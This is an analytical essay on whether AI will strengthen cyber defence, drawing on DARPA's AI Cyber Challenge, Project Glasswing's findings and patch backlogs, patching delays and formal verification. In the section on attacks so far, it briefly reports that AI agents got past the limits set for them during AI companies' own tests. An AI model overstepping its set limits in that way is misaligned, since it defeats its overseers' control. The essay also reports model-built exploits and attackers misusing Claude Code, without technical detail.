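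Healey expects AI to first return the world to conditions like those of 2003, with more flaws than defenders can patch. After what he calls "years of hell", new software might replace the old, and deception would matter more again. He also doubts that AI defences will reach everyone. He expects them to protect rich, well-run organisations and the customers of large AI companies, but mostly not industrial equipment, hospital devices and home routers. Most other countries would have to depend on American or Chinese companies. Politics could also interrupt the protection, as when the US government briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models in 2026.

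Easterly wrote that success would depend on "human judgment, institutional will" and organisations ready to act on what AI finds. Healey replies that these were missing in the past. Easterly could answer that they were missing because nobody paid vendors to have them, which is why she wants liability and more demanding customers. That answer works for a software company in the United States, but it does little to help a hospital abroad that uses equipment from a maker that has gone out of business.

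Schneier also expects attackers to adapt. Once the easy flaws are gone, he writes, they will trick users, steal passwords, or exploit things a system allows but its designers never foresaw. He considers this progress of a sort. Easterly could agree, since she has never promised that attacks would stop. A flaw in a common product lets one attacker hit thousands of victims with the same program, whereas deceiving people has usually had to be done one person at a time. If attackers had to work that way again, there should be far fewer successful attacks, even if some attackers were very good at it.

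This defence holds only while deception takes a lot of human effort. Schneier points out that AI-generated fake audio and video already make people easier to fool, and Healey cites a report that AI-written phishing messages have begun to outperform those of professional human testers. If an AI can hold a separate, convincing conversation with each of ten thousand clerks, attackers could deceive people on the scale that software flaws once allowed. Repairing the code would not stop them, so Easterly would have to rely instead on identity systems that do not depend on a clerk spotting the lie.

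## What the evidence shows about finding, fixing and writing code

Attackers have the most reason to switch to deception if AI removes the easier flaws first. Tests and public records since August 2025 show that AI is good at finding flaws, but people fix them much more slowly than AI finds them.

### Finding flaws

Two months before Easterly's essay appeared, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of code for them.

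Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, which meant the systems had found 77% and patched 61%. The corrected count is 63, so they found 86% and patched 68%, leaving 20 flaws unpatched. At the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 on each task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11 of them.

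These are the combined results of seven systems, so a company running only one of them would probably have found fewer flaws. The organisers also knew where the planted flaws were and could check an answer quickly. In ordinary software, someone has to work out whether each report describes a real flaw.

That problem arose on a large scale in Project Glasswing. About 50 partner organisations searched their own code with Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. The network company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join.

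Outsiders cannot check the partners' totals, but Anthropic keeps a public dashboard for the open-source search. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 candidates there, which are crashes or suspected flaws recorded before review. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real.

That rate is less impressive than it looks. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the competing figures, points out that it covers only about 17% of the candidates. It also counts a bug as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers, the people who look after the project, do not plan to fix it. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of bugs. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found that, among findings both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical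 and the maintainers 51.3%.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had worse results. In May he checked five findings that Anthropic's model had labelled as confirmed, and only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. By November he had received another 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as minor. One project cannot represent 680, but curl's results are a reason not to apply the 94% figure to findings that no security firm has reviewed.

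There is also a dispute about how much of this is new. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic released too little detail. Results from the browser Firefox count against him, at least for Anthropic's own models. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, later found and fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview. But the two searches covered different versions of Firefox and may have involved different amounts of effort, and a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 does not show how Mythos compares with other companies' models.

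The newer model is more clearly ahead at turning flaws into attacks. Anthropic gave it five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, it produced a working attack in 181 of the 250 attempts. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. The engine was tested without the browser's other defences, so the 72% success rate doesn't measure how often the model could break into people's browsers. The result still supports the pessimists, because Stamos had thought in March that AI might need six months to a year to get good at this step.

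Easterly is right that AI can find flaws in software, whichever model found them. Epoch AI, a research group, counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 major software organisations disclosed each month. The June 2026 total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Part of the rise may come from more people looking, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but those people would have found far fewer flaws without AI tools.

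### Getting flaws fixed

Anthropic's dashboard shows what happened to the model's findings in open-source software. The May counts of reports and patches below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which quoted the dashboard when it opened.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
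| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported findings with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Some of those may never need a patch, because 3,225 of the November reports went to maintainers without an outside firm's review and may include false alarms.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted the entries marked "fixed" in the dashboard's detailed ledger. The dashboard's headline total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows that maintainers have released a fix. That total was 421 in early September, so by this measure maintainers patched about 200 flaws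 in the same two months. The critics' broader point still holds, because at 100 patches a month maintainers would need more than three and a half years to work through the 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

Fixing a flaw is slow mainly because people have to confirm it, check that the patch breaks nothing and release it. The DARPA systems needed less than an hour to write a patch, while Anthropic says a serious bug found by its model takes two weeks on average to patch. In October Anthropic said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to projects that asked for everything, and it responded to the backlog with a scanning service that lets maintainers request a search and sort the results themselves. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later found many duplicates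 among its reported findings and removed them from its totals.

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only as public posts, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped all its security work from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón, who took part in the break, writes in *Newsletter #017* (2026) that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work for JavaScript. No emergency arose during the break, and the foundation still published a record 34 flaws in September.

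Companies have fixed flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers have. In three weeks, business customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as the maintainers patched from Anthropic's reports in more than five months. Anthropic attributes the difference to ownership, since the businesses did not have to go through volunteers. The businesses also had a reason to act, because they owned the code and had paid for the tool.

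This comparison helps Easterly's case that AI makes repair cheap for an owner who wants it done. It also supports her wish for AI companies to fund open-source security, because her plan is weakest where it relies on volunteers. Anthropic gave open-source security organisations $4 million through Glasswing and has since announced a fund with $35 million in credits for its models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The total is about 4% of the billion-dollar fund Easterly proposed. Most of it is in credits, which pay for Claude to do more work but do not give volunteers more time to check the results.

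### Getting patches installed

Once a patch exists, most organisations take months to install it. The credit-rating company Moody's found that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use and 107 days for other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Organisations seem to give the dangerous flaws priority, but they patch them only about three weeks sooner. The data date from February 2026, so they show how long patching took before Glasswing's AI-found flaws arrived, but not whether it has become faster since.

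Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that at 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old. A firm that patches most flaws quickly could still have a percentage this high. Suppose 100 flaws appear each month, and the firm patches 90 immediately and never patches the other ten. After five years it has 600 open flaws, and 570 of them, or 95%, are more than three months old. The figure shows that firms leave some serious flaws open for a long time, but not that they are slow to patch most of them.

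Attackers exploit such old flaws. In *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) examined 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The median flaw was confirmed as exploited 272 days after it was published, and 47% took more than a year. Attackers may have started earlier than the confirmation dates suggest, but the exploitation of the Smart Install flaw long after its publication was evidently not a rare case.

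About 30% of the catalogued flaws had a confirmed attack before publication or within a month after it. A typical organisation takes 87 days to act, which is too late for these flaws, and AI is likely to make this group larger. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build working attacks from the public clues a project leaves while it prepares a fix. If he is right, keeping a flaw quiet until the patch is ready will protect users less than it used to.

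The figures on installation favour Easterly's critics on the next few years. They also strengthen her case against relying on patches.

### Writing safer code

About two thirds of the individual flaws that Anthropic's dashboard lists with a public catalogue number are memory errors. One was in OpenSC, a program for using smart cards, which copied data into a 32-byte block without limiting how much it copied. That is essentially the same mistake as in Smart Install, and it supports Easterly's remark that AI is finding the same categories of flaws as before. The two-thirds share may overstate how common memory errors are, because they often crash programs, and automated searches detect crashes easily.

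Rust and other memory-safe languages would prevent most errors of this kind, but not the remaining third. One of the most serious flaws found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site could have looked genuine. A faithful translation of the code into Rust could have kept the flaw.

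Runtime Verification, a company that checks software for correctness, describes a test of whether a Rust rewrite kept the behaviour of the original C code. After its engineers fixed one mismatch, the two versions agreed in all 54,019 runs, which covered 93% of the possible steps between pieces of the code. The mismatch also led them to a real defect, a calculation of a block's size that could overflow and give the wrong answer. This is good evidence that careful rewriting works on a contained piece of code, but the owner of a water plant with a million lines of code would still have to worry about the untested steps.

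Tests can cover only a tiny share of possible inputs. A message of just eight bytes can take about 18 billion billion values, and a computer testing a million a second would need more than 500,000 years to try them all. Formal verification avoids this by proving that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. For Smart Install, the property could be that the switch never writes past the end of the block. If the program copies a message only when its length fits and rejects it otherwise, those two cases cover every possible message. A proof-checking program then confirms each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or program that wrote it.

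The obstacle to formal verification has been the labour it requires. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took experts 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs concern the compiled code, which is the version a computer runs, so they also cover mistakes a compiler introduces when it translates the program. Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases had to patch the code before it could prove anything about it.

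Claude proved something narrower than the security of 123 libraries. One kind of proof shows that a test program using a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The program is compiled for RISC-V, a family of chips, and does one thing at a time. The proof doesn't cover longer inputs, programs that do several things at once, or parts of the library that the test never uses, so these could still cause problems.

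The choice of property matters even more. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude describe a program in mathematical form and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call the result good news, but stress that a proof applies only to the description and the property that someone chose. As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. Runtime Verification sells help with that decision, but the point holds regardless. A model can specify freedom from memory errors without asking anyone, because almost every program should have that property, but it needs someone who knows the water plant to say who should be allowed to stop a pump.

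The proofs make Easterly's hopes for legacy code more realistic than they were when she wrote the essay. They also support Paranj's proposal that machines check code against fixed rules before it ships. Neither the proofs nor the Rust rewrite shows whether the ordinary code that programmers now produce with AI is safer than the code they wrote before, so there is less evidence for her claim about new code than for her hopes for legacy code.

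### Attacks so far

Anthropic reported that suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its programming tool, Claude Code, in a 2025 campaign against about 30 organisations, according to SC Media. Moody's analysts wrote in October 2026 that AI agents could already break into systems within days. Their evidence included cases where agents got past the limits set for them during AI companies' own tests. The analysts knew of no public case of an attacker doing anything on the same scale, and thought that high computing costs and restricted access to the best models were holding attackers back for now.

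That restraint may not last long. Moody's cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to seven months behind the best models in cyber skills, down from six to ten months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so by that estimate open-weight models would have caught up with it between August and November. Easterly had expected adversaries to have such models by May 2027. The estimate is an average across tests and does not show that any particular model has reached that level, but it suggests that defenders got a shorter head start than she hoped.

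VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws that Anthropic had found, and so far knew of attacks on only two. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number of attacks would also be low if defenders found the flaws first and fixed them. The count also would not include a flaw that attackers discovered with their own AI.

Most flaws never matter to attackers. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), a Microsoft analysis of real attacks, found that the attacks were concentrated in a small group of high-impact flaws. Fixing thousands of others would improve software without making break-ins much rarer, while a single repair to a widely used firewall could prevent more harm than hundreds of repairs to programs that nobody attacks. This weakens any argument based on the total number of flaws found or fixed, including Anthropic's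 37,966 candidates and the critics' complaint about how few have patches.

Counts of software flaws don't measure how many break-ins happen without one. An intruder who logs in with a former bookkeeper's account at a clinic, for example, does not appear in CISA's catalogue or on Anthropic's dashboard. Ransomware gangs can get in the same way, so even a large drop in unpatched flaws would not by itself show that Easterly's forecast for ransomware was coming true.
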